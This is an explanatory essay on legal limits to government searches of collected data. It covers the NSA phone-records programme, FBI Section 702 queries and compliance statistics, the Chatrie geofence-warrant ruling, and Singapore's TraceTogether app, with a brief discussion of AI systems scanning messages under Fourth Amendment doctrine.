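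The NSA mainly blamed misunderstandings among its staff. The people who reviewed the first report had used the same terms to mean different things, and nobody had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton doubted that this explained everything. NSA lawyers had approved the alert-list procedure, which the agency defended as similar to its practice with other data. If so, he wrote, the root of the problem was the agency's decision to treat the phone records like data not subject to the court's rules. The agency made that decision deliberately, even if nobody intended to spy on innocent people.

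To follow the search rule, the NSA had to know about every program that could reach the records and which of them checked for approval. The limit on location data was much easier to follow because the towers were not in the database, so even a program the NSA had forgotten could not search for them.

### When the government says it has collected something

In March 2013, three months before the leak, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". After the leak, he compared the agency's stored data to a library and told NBC that, to him, collecting Americans' data meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it. He later said that he had misunderstood the question and was thinking of a different programme.

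Clapper's comparison resembles the Defense Department's 1982 definition of collection. The staff handbook that The Intercept reported on summed it up as "gathering, plus", meaning that an employee had to gather the information and also do something that showed an intention to use or keep it. The NSA's own manual on Americans' privacy, USSID 18, defined collection as intentionally selecting particular communications for further processing.

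Such definitions can also remove a limit on retention. In C4ISRNET's *4 major changes coming to DoD intel policy* (2016), a Pentagon official explained that the old wording let agencies keep information about Americans indefinitely as long as nobody analysed it, because the deadline for deletion had not started to run. The phone-records programme was stricter about retention, since the court's five-year limit ran from the day the NSA received each record.

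When the programme reached the ordinary courts, the government argued that storing someone's records does not injure her unless an official reviews them. This is close to Craig Mundie's claim that data are inert until someone uses them. The argument has some force, because no person ever looked at the vast majority of the records, and a caller whose number never appeared in a search would have noticed no difference.

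### *ACLU v. Clapper*

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of the phone company Verizon, sued six days after The Guardian's story appeared. To bring the case, it had to show that the programme had injured it. The government argued that the chance of the ACLU's numbers ever appearing in a search was only speculative.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that the ACLU was complaining about the collection itself, which had certainly happened. He compared it to a seizure, which the US Constitution treats separately from a search. If the police unlawfully take a woman's diary, she can object before anyone opens it. Lynch also thought that if the programme discouraged people from contacting the ACLU, it did so from the moment the government collected the records. The record of a call to a hotline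 can reveal that the caller is a victim of rape or is contemplating suicide, even if nobody records the conversation.

The court also found that the government was searching everyone's records, including the ACLU's, because its computers had to go through the whole database to find the calls that matched a seed. The ACLU could clearly have objected if officials had done this by hand. Lynch held that using a machine might make the intrusion smaller but did not remove the right to sue.

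In Dorf on Law's *Standing in the 2nd Circuit Bulk Metadata Case* (2015), a law professor wanted the Supreme Court to uphold the ruling that taking the records can itself be an injury, but guessed that most of the justices would reject it. His students had disagreed about whether sorting by a computer harms anyone. emptywheel's *Did the Second Circuit Decision Also Blow Up SPCMA* (2015) cited the lawyer Faiza Patel, who had pointed out that the ruling might also conflict with the definition of collection in the Defense Department's regulation. The department changed that definition the following year.

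The ruling on injury established only that the ACLU could sue. The ACLU won because Section 215 covered records relevant to an investigation, and the court held that everyone's records were not relevant just because some might become useful later. The judges did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and they let it continue while Congress debated a replacement.

### The records stay with the phone companies

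President Obama had already tightened the rules on how the NSA could use the records in early 2014. He cut the searches from three steps to two, which in PCLOB's example reduces the phone numbers reached from 427,575 to 5,700. He also required a judge to approve each seed number except in an emergency. Congress went further in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection that November. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two steps of a number the court had approved.

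The government still received a large amount of data under this acquisition rule. In 2017 it had 40 targets under the new procedure and received more than 534 million call records, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The total includes duplicates, such as two companies' records of the same call.

The new system also broke down. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had acquired under the Act since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some it had no right to receive. Its general counsel, Glenn Gerstell, told The New York Times that some of the records of targets' calls had been wrong. When the agency used the numbers in them to request the next set of records, it received those of people with no connection to any target. It could not separate these from the lawful records, so it deleted them all.

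An acquisition rule had therefore failed for much the same reason as the search rule in 2009. A complicated system contained an error that people took a long time to notice. This time the NSA emptied the database. It could do so without losing access to recent records, because the phone companies still held their own copies and the agency could ask for them again.

The agency found more problems in October 2018 and suspended the programme in early 2019. The Trump administration asked Congress that August to renew the power permanently in case it became useful again, but the law expired in March 2020.

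PCLOB reviewed the programme again in February 2020. It found no deliberate abuse, but reported that the NSA had spent about $100 million on the programme over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into a person named in one report and took no further action, and it opened an investigation based on the other.

The weak results do not show that Congress should have left the larger database in place. In 2014 PCLOB recommended closing it after finding no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Two of the board's five members objected to the recommendation. In seven years the database had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might have found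 him anyway.

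## Searching for Americans in data collected on foreigners

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the US government collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Its limits on collection are stricter than those of the phone-records programme, because the agencies must select each target and may not select an American. But foreigners correspond with Americans, and the agencies keep those messages too. Most of the argument about the law is about what officials may do with them afterwards, especially whether the FBI may search them for an American by name.

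### How an American's email enters the store

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the kinds of intelligence they want, along with rules for choosing targets, searching the results and handling information about Americans. The court does not approve individual targets. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists four kinds of intelligence, covering foreign governments, terrorism, the spread of weapons and the international drug trade.

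An analyst then picks a target. The target must be a foreigner who appears to be outside the United States and is likely to have information of one of these kinds. The government does not have to suspect the target of any wrongdoing. The analyst enters the target's email address or phone number, and the company that provides the service must hand over the communications. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

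Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Ankara because of what he knows about a foreign weapons programme, and a professor in Chicago writes to him about a conference. Targeting him gives the agency her emails to him and his replies, but not the rest of her mailbox. This is called incidental collection. In 2014 the board concluded unanimously that the programme would be a poor tool for monitoring political activists. But a journalist or an immigration lawyer may write to many foreigners, some of whom may be targets.

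Congress has narrowed collection in one respect. The NSA once also gathered messages that mentioned a target's address but were not sent to or from the target. The agency stopped in 2017, Congress banned the practice in 2024, and the government says it has not resumed.

The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, also widened collection. It added the drug trade to the permitted subjects and let the government compel help from almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. Congress wanted to cover one type of technology company that the surveillance court had ruled was outside the old definition. The law's text would allow broader use, but the Department of Justice promised in letters to apply the new wording only to that type of company, and it has told the board's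 staff that it is keeping the promise.

The FBI can search much less of the data than the NSA and the CIA can, because it receives only the communications of targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations. In 2025, these were about 3 per cent of all targets, or roughly 10,500 people.

### Searching for an American by name

Suppose an FBI agent suspects that foreign spies have approached the professor. He can search the FBI's system for her name or email address and find any messages she exchanged with the targets whose communications the FBI holds. He doesn't need a warrant for this search, even though the government would have to show a judge probable cause that she was an agent of a foreign power before wiretapping her directly for intelligence purposes. Critics therefore call these queries "backdoor searches".

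The agent must still meet a use rule with three parts. He must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search so that it doesn't bring up a lot of other material. He could probably search for the professor because a known spy mentioned her, but probably not for everyone in her department.

Until 2024 the FBI could also search the data purely for evidence of a crime. In 2018 Congress began requiring agents in certain ordinary criminal investigations to get a court order before reading what they found. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have. The 2024 law banned searches purely for evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet legal duties such as giving evidence to a defendant. The FBI ran 114 such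 searches in 2024 and 1,081 in 2025, though the second figure may count some more than once. The FBI has said it had more evidence to disclose in court cases in 2025. The Department of Justice has reported no improper searches of this kind since the law passed.

### Protesters, donors and relatives

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, lists some of the people officials have improperly searched for in its briefing *FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches*. They include members of Congress, journalists, political commentators, 141 Black Lives Matter protesters and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

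An FBI analyst who believed that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign searched for all its donors, thousands of people, in one batch. According to a 2022 surveillance court opinion, the Department of Justice later found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search. The analyst's suspicion may have been reasonable for those eight, but it did not justify searching for the other donors.

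A few people searched for private reasons. In a 2018 opinion, Judge James Boasberg of the surveillance court described an FBI contract linguist who had run searches on himself, other FBI employees and relatives. Most recorded violations had other causes. Justice Department auditors often found that agents had misunderstood the standard, and some agents had searched the Section 702 data unintentionally, as NSA analysts had done with the phone records before 2009.

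In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI's violations of the search rules, "pervasive just a few years ago", were no longer happening on that scale.

### Why the number of searches fell

The FBI reported nearly 3 million search terms for Americans in 2021 and 5,518 in 2024. Several changes account for the drop, and only some of them protected anyone's privacy.

| Year, from December to November | Search terms for Americans | Changes affecting the figure |
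|---|---|---|
| 2021 | nearly 3 million | A few enormous batches; new software default from the summer |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of the new default and of legal approval for large batches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Written reasons before each search and legal approval for every batch, both from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval before every search from April; some searches missing from the count |
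| 2025 | 7,413 | Some searches missing from the count |

Until the summer of 2021, when an agent looked someone up, the FBI's system searched several databases at once, including the Section 702 data unless the agent excluded it. Many agents therefore searched that data by accident. The default then changed so that agents had to choose to include it.

The number of searches fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of that reporting year to 223,041 in the second, but the new default did not cause most of the drop. Almost all of the searches in the first half came from several batches that one user ran to find possible American victims of a Russian hacking campaign against critical infrastructure. In June 2021 the FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more terms.

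The FBI also changed its method of counting. It used to count every search, but now it counts each search term once a year. If an agent looks up the professor's email address on ten days in a year, the old method counts ten searches and the new one counts one. The change lowers the total for 2021 from about 3.4 million to nearly 3 million, and for 2022 from around 200,000 to 119,383. Comparing the old figure for 2021 with the new one for 2024 therefore exaggerates the fall, though it is very large by either method.

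The later decline is probably due more to the approval rules. Since April 2024, a supervisor or lawyer has had to approve every search for an American in advance, except in emergencies, and the agent has had to write down the reason. A lawyer must approve searches for religious figures, and the FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians or journalists. An FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer then check each recorded search.

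These steps discourage unjustified searches, but they may also discourage justified ones. The department told the board's staff that agents might be avoiding searches because of the paperwork, the constant audits and the fear of punishment for honest mistakes. It had also heard that some agents were reading through the data by hand instead. If so, agents may be running fewer searches without reading fewer of Americans' messages, since an agent who reads all of a target's correspondence also reads the messages from any Americans who wrote to him.

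The count then rose by just over a third in 2025, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described as a slight increase. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and other sensitive subjects rose much faster, from 227 to 839. The FBI attributed this to operational needs and to agents' growing familiarity with the rules, but said it had not formally studied the reasons.

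### Searches that nobody logged

All the recent figures leave out an unknown number of searches. Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems had included a "participants filter". After searching for a foreign target's messages, an agent could open a list of people who had been in contact with the target, choose one and see that person's messages.

If the agent looked up the engineer in Ankara and then chose the Chicago professor from the list, he had in effect searched for an American, but the FBI treated this as sorting the results of the first search. The software did not prompt him to give a reason or seek approval, and it kept no record that auditors could use to check the search later.

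Lawyers at the Department of Justice noticed the filter in August 2024 while reviewing a field office. They took until February 2025 to decide that using it counted as a query. The FBI then switched the filter off, rebuilt it to record each use and prompt users with the usual questions, and turned it back on.

The board's staff judged that the danger to privacy was minimal because the filter almost always showed only messages the first search had already found. The Department of Justice thought most, though not necessarily all, of the filtered searches would have met the legal standard.

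The staff have a point, since an agent who could already read the engineer's messages could have come across the professor's without the filter. But every query returns a subset of data the government has already collected. The rules on queries exist because searching for one person is much easier than finding her by reading. An agent may have a good reason to examine the engineer's correspondence but none to examine the professor's.

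No one can check how agents used the filter, either. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an analysis on the national security law site Just Security, points out that the Department of Justice told the surveillance court it had no access to the historical data needed to do so. The department found no sign that agents had used the filter for prohibited searches, but this is weak evidence because the system did not record the searches.

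On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court again objected to filtering tools. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that the judge approved the programme for another year but raised concerns about tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), relying on newspaper reports, said the FBI had been using a second tool much like the first, apparently with the Department of Justice's approval. The American Prospect (2026), quoting The New York Times, said the court had ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters to follow the rules on searches for Americans.

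The opinion is still secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the violations were. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee who has read it, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The government is supposed to review significant opinions for release within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 13 September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion. On 24 November, the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it.

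### A 98 per cent compliance rate at three speeds

In the first year after the 2024 law, 98.66 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans followed all the rules, according to the Department of Justice's audits. The audits covered every search the FBI had identified as being for an American, so the figure is more reliable than earlier ones based on samples. The figure doesn't include searches made through the filter.

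A high compliance rate can still leave many violations if there are enough searches. Suppose that exactly 98 per cent of searches comply. With 5,000 searches a year, about the FBI's recent level, 100 would break the rules. With 3 million, about the level of 2021, 60,000 would. An automated agent running one search every second, day and night, would make about 31.5 million searches a year, and about 630,000 of them would break the rules.

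Checking the searches also becomes harder. The FBI's seven auditors review its searches for Americans every week. In 2025 they had an average of about 140 search terms a week to check, or 20 each. With the automated agent, each auditor would have to check 86,400 searches a week. The FBI would have to check only a sample or use software to check them, and it could no longer have a person approve each search in advance.

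The compliance rate would probably not stay at 98 per cent. Software can check more reliably than a tired official whether a form has been filled in, and it can log everything, but it can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. The FBI's own figures show the effect of a repeated mistake on a small scale. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29 per cent of the searches in the audited sample broke the rules, largely because one analyst had misunderstood them. Without that analyst's errors, the figure would have been 1.61 per cent.

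Batch searches have the same weakness. An agent with fifty phone numbers from a captured terrorist's phone can search for all of them with one written reason. The auditors count the whole batch as a violation if even one number fails the test, so the statistics somewhat overstate the misconduct. After lawyers began to approve every batch in September 2023, auditors found only a few improper batch searches, even though the number of searches made in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025. That approach works as long as lawyers have time to review each batch.

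The amount of data stored limits the harm that searches can do, however fast they run. A search for an American who has never written to a target returns nothing, and the FBI's system can search data on only 3 per cent of targets.

### The value of searches and the case for warrants

The agencies argue that Section 702 is among their most valuable sources. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information that the NSA obtained through it. The board's staff also credit it with helping to stop a planned attack on a concert in Europe.

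These examples show the value of collecting foreigners' messages, and most critics of the searches would let that collection continue. The staff give fewer public examples in which a search for an American mattered. In 2023 the FBI searched for an American who had been researching infrastructure sites to attack, and the results helped it follow his plans as he moved between messaging services. Searches have also helped identify victims of foreign hackers and prepare for negotiations over American hostages.

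The Brennan Center replies that in each of the published cases the government could apparently have gotten a warrant or used an exception, such as the one for emergencies. It says the FBI could ask possible hacking victims for their consent. That may work for a company or a senator, but it would be hard to ask everyone on the huge list of possible victims that accounted for most of the 2021 searches. Those people also had the least reason to object, because the FBI was trying to warn them.

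A harder problem for the warrant proposal is that agents often search at the start of an inquiry, to find out whether a tip is worth following. According to ODNI, they may not yet have the probable cause a warrant requires. George Croner, a former NSA lawyer, has argued that looking through lawfully collected messages is not a new search and that a warrant requirement would make the programme much less useful. Supporters of warrants see the lack of probable cause as a reason not to search an American's private messages.

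The fall in searches weakens one of the government's older objections, that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would let agents first check, without a warrant, whether an American had been in contact with a target. Just Security reports that, by the government's own statistics, this check would rule out 62 to 98 per cent of cases. For the 7,413 search terms used in 2025, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 warrant applications.

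A warrant requirement might also ease agents' fear of making mistakes. At present, an agent who searches without enough justification may face discipline, whereas a judge would simply refuse a weak warrant application. But the requirement would not by itself have caught the filter searches, because the FBI did not regard them as queries. The FBI's software would also have had to detect that an agent needed a warrant.

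The board has changed its emphasis since 2023, when it recommended that a court approve individual searches. Its staff issued the 2026 report without a vote because the board lacked a quorum. The report covers only developments since 2023 and finds the new rules encouraging. It describes the procedures that the court approved in 2025, so it does not assess the March 2026 ruling.

### *United States v. Hasbajrami*

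In September 2011 the authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a sentence of 15 years. The government revealed only afterwards that some of its evidence came from earlier surveillance under Section 702. The court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal.

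The Second Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled against the phone-records programme, decided in 2019 that the government could lawfully collect his emails with foreign targets without a warrant. But it held that searching the stored emails for an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches and seizures. The court compared this to an arrest, during which the police may seize a person's phone but need a warrant to search it.

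The judges also warned that if the government could store large numbers of Americans' messages and search them later for no particular reason, the programme would begin "to look more like a dragnet". They did not know enough about the searches for Hasbajrami to decide whether these had been lawful, so they sent the case back to the trial court.

In December 2024 the trial court ruled that such searches require a warrant unless an exception applies. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence. As the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains, the court accepted that the searches served national security, but found that the government had not shown how getting a warrant would have hindered it. The FBI had searched over many months and faced no emergency that left it too little time to ask a judge.

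Hasbajrami still did not get the evidence excluded. The agents had followed court-approved procedures, and in 2011 they could not have been expected to know that they needed a warrant. He appealed again, and the case was pending in March 2026. People the FBI searches for but never charges are even less likely to challenge a search, because they usually do not learn of it.

The ruling does not bind the surveillance court, which decided in 2024 that the searches need no warrant. If the Second Circuit upholds the trial court, the FBI could still have the surveillance court's permission to search without a warrant, but ordinary courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont might refuse to admit what it found as evidence.

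### Collection after the law lapsed

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. Collection continues because the law lets existing court approvals run until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court approved the current certification in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data, and the court still supervises the programme. Once the certification expires, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target.

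Distrust of the people in charge contributed to the lapse. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the national intelligence office. The appointment did not change the law's rules on searches, but those rules depended heavily on officials inside the government to enforce them.

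Support has since partly recovered. Three senior officials, including the attorney general and the head of the CIA, wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the law. The Republican senator Mike Rounds said the plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants a renewal this year. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), Himes expects that Congress would otherwise pass "a very different 702" in early 2027, after his party takes control.

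Ron Wyden and other critics want to wait for that Congress because they expect it to be more willing to require warrants. In 2024, a warrant amendment failed in the House by a single vote. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate. As of early December 2026, Congress had still not restored the law.

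## Google's location database and Singapore's contact-tracing app

Governments can also search data that people handed over for ordinary reasons, unlike Section 702 data, which came from surveillance. Google's Location History recorded where a user's phone was about every two minutes, even when the phone was not in use. It combined satellite, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and phone-mast signals, and could place the phone within about 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. Users looked up restaurants they had visited or routes they had walked, and Google used the records to improve its apps and target advertisements. Google kept all users' records together on its own servers.

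The service was off by default, but Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), about 592 million people had turned it on by October 2018.

Police then began using the database, which most of those people had never heard of, to investigate crimes. In 2016 Google received its first "geofence warrant", a court order to identify the phones that had been near a crime scene. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021 they made up over a quarter of all warrants it received in the United States. Apple, which had no comparable database, reported receiving 36 such warrants in 2022 and 26 in 2023.

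### From 19 phones to three names

On 20 May 2019 an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police could not identify him, but he had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached. In June they obtained a geofence warrant for a circle with a radius of 150 metres, which also included a nearby church.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how the search narrowed in three steps. Google first gave the police the movements of 19 unnamed users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, now including those outside the circle. Finally, the police picked three, and Google supplied their names, email addresses and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery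 and left for a residential area straight afterwards.

Google had worked out this procedure with law enforcement as the demands multiplied. The warrant gave the police very little guidance on how to choose among the users. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the police first asked for further data on all 19, and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Even so, the records of three of the nine showed journeys to or from homes, a school and a hospital. The use rule that protected the other ten people was Google's own policy, which it could have dropped.

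### The Supreme Court's ruling

The US government argued that Chatrie had no constitutional right to object, because he had given his location to Google. It relied on the "third-party doctrine", which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers. Under this doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company accept the risk that the company will pass it to the police.

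The court had already made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained at least a week of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the police generally needed a warrant. Such records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and anyone who carries a phone can hardly avoid creating them. The court did not decide whether the police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant.

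On 29 June 2026 the court ruled by six votes to three that obtaining Chatrie's two hours of records was also a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Location History was even more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*, since it typically logged a phone 720 times a day instead of about 100. Even a short period of records can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. The police could also choose the most useful two hours afterwards, because Google had stored the rest as well. Kagan rejected the argument that users had volunteered their data, reasoning that sending an email or saving a photo on a phone also takes a deliberate step.

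Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property. Chatrie could view, export and delete his records, and his agreement with Google called them "your" information. Google was therefore looking after his property, much as a valet looks after a customer's car.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that Chatrie had chosen an optional service and allowed Google to use the data for its own business, so the bank-records precedent should have decided the case. Two hours of movements around a credit union also revealed much less than a week of movements everywhere. Alito asked why people should have rights in their phone's location but not in their bank records, which can show their donations and their visits to a psychiatrist. The majority did not fully answer this question, and a bank card is almost as hard to live without as a phone.

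Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that it did not protect data Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed about his public movements. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's complaint that the court should not have decided the case. The police had relied on a warrant in good faith, which usually lets prosecutors use the evidence, and Google had since abandoned the database.

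The ruling did not settle whether the warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, must now decide whether the police had good enough grounds at each step and whether the warrant described the search precisely enough. Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the second and third steps failed because no judge had checked the officers' choices. In October, the legal news service Mealey's (2026) reported that the court had scheduled a hearing (*4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*). A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

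### Whose records a machine searches

To find the 19 phones in Midlothian, Google's software had to check the records of every user with Location History, most of whom had never been to Virginia. Chatrie argued that this made the warrant a "general warrant", which lets officials search wherever they like and which the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court left this argument to the Fourth Circuit as well.

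A geofence warrant may never be lawful if running the software counts as searching everyone in Google's location database, because the police cannot have grounds to suspect hundreds of millions of people. The size of the database hardly matters if only the people the software reports count as having been searched.

In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2026) argues that courts should judge a scan mainly by its filter (the criteria for a match) and by what the results expose to human observation. If a user was at home in Ohio during the robbery, the police learned only that her phone was not near one credit union in Virginia. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, submitted to the Supreme Court, compares the scan to trying a key in a lock, because someone whose key does not fit learns nothing about the room behind the door.

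Kerr also pointed out that Google could have filed the records by place instead of by user. Its software could then have opened only the file for that part of Midlothian, and the police would have received the same 19 results. It would be odd if the rights of 592 million people depended on how Google organized its records.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the opposite view in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a postal worker. It held that Google had to search all 592 million accounts while the police had "no idea who they are looking for". The court called this search "general, exploratory rummaging", even though its results might be narrow. It still let prosecutors use the evidence, because the police had acted in good faith. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2024) similarly wants courts to put the old principle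 against rummaging at the centre of cases about digital surveillance.

Colorado's Supreme Court came closer to Kerr's position in *People v. Seymour* (2023). After a fatal arson, investigators asked Google who had searched for the house's address in the two weeks before the fire. Google's software went through its search records and found five internet addresses. The court accepted that this was a search under the state's constitution, but held that the narrow search term greatly reduced the intrusion.

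Kerr's account better describes what happened to the user in Ohio. No one read her records, and she was no worse off than if Google had filed them by place. But it explains less about the power a large database gives to whoever chooses the next filter. Kagan was concerned about that power when she rejected the government's argument about the two hours. She wrote that the police could reach all of a user's movements, and that then choosing a short period was more a convenience for them than a limit. In the phone-records case, the Second Circuit had likewise let the ACLU sue over searches that only a computer had carried out.

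### An AI system that reads everything and reports little

Kerr applies his approach to AI queries too, but his comparison with a key fits them less well. In his brief he called a digital filter "dumb" because it checks for a match and moves on. Google's software compared coordinates with a circle on a map, and anyone could state in advance what a match would reveal. If the police instead asked an AI system to read everyone's messages and report anyone who seemed to be planning violence, the system would have to interpret jokes, quarrels and song lyrics, and nobody could say beforehand exactly what would count as a match.

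A short answer can also expose people it does not name. If a manager asks an assistant which of his ten employees have never seen a psychiatrist, and it lists nine, he can infer that the tenth probably has. Kerr's test can cover this case because it counts what a result implies as well as what it states.

A system that reports only crimes is a harder case. The Supreme Court has held that a trained dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only illegal drugs. By the same reasoning, a program that read every private message in the country would not be conducting a search if it reported only proof of crime.

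No real program would be that accurate. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a hypothetical algorithm that flags a man who has bought fertiliser and a large truck and emailed someone in Lebanon. The algorithm reports only his name, but an agent then reads his bank records, purchases, browsing history and list of contacts. The man had in fact emailed his uncle for advice on expanding his farm. If such a system scanned the messages of 100 million innocent people and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, officials would have 10,000 innocent people to investigate.

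On Kerr's view, an AI system that reads everything could be acceptable if someone fixed a narrow question in advance, people saw only the matches, and the system kept nothing else in its logs or memory. A judge could check the question before the search, as critics of Section 702 want for searches about Americans. On the Fifth Circuit's view, the system would be conducting a search by reading the data, and giving only a brief answer would not make that search acceptable.

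Police have begun to search AI companies' records in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child-exploitation case in which a suspect told an undercover investigator about his conversations with ChatGPT. He had asked it what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025 federal authorities obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt around 18 April.

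The prompt was so unusual that the warrant probably exposed nobody else. But the same chat logs could identify everyone who asked about abortion pills or a planned protest. As of May 2026, no federal court had issued a binding ruling on such warrants.

### Google moves the records to users' phones

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on users' own devices and shorten the default storage period from 18 months to three. The US government later told the Supreme Court that Google had deleted the central records by the end of July 2025. Users can still keep a backup on Google's servers, encrypted so that Google cannot read it. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data.

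The police can still get a warrant to search a suspect's phone, but they can no longer ask Google which phones were at a crime scene, because Google has no common database to search. Storing location data on phones therefore protects the many people the police have no reason to suspect, while leaving a way to investigate a suspect.

The move had some drawbacks for users. In March 2025 a technical fault erased some people's location histories, and people without a backup could not recover the data.

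The loss to the police is harder to estimate. Geofence warrants helped solve some serious crimes, including the Midlothian robbery. But Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's policy on them, told Kerr that they were not "much more than investigative lottery tickets", and that the police abandoned many before asking for names. He gave no figures, so this is only an informed impression.

The police also have other sources. They can ask a phone company for every phone that connected to a mast near a crime, and courts disagree about whether this is a search. They can send geofence warrants to other app makers, and government agencies can buy location data from brokers. Google could bring its database back, but it would have to change its software and gather the records again from users' phones, which outsiders would probably notice.

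### TraceTogether

Singapore's government launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. When two users came close to each other, their phones exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal. Each phone stored the codes it received for about 25 days and did not record where the meeting took place. A user who tested positive uploaded the stored codes to the health ministry. The ministry could match the codes to phone numbers, call the contacts and tell them to quarantine.

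The government promised on the app's website to use the data only for contact tracing. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's digital programmes, repeated this promise at a press conference in June 2020. By January 2021 nearly 80 per cent of residents had the app or a small token that did the same job, and the government planned to require one of them for entry to shops and workplaces.

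On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. Singapore's criminal procedure code lets them demand almost any material they need for a case, and TraceTogether was not exempt. The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day. Balakrishnan told parliament that he had not thought of the code when he made his promise. The police had already sought the data once, in a murder investigation, and had obtained nothing useful.

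The promise was a policy. A statute much older than the app overrode it, so no official had to repeal the promise to make this possible. The OECD's principles allow this kind of exception.

In February 2021 parliament passed an urgent law that limited use of the data to contact tracing and investigating seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, serious sexual offences and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. An official who used the data for anything else faced up to two years in prison and a fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars. The law gave users more protection than they had in January, when the police could demand the data in any criminal case, but less than Balakrishnan had promised the previous June.

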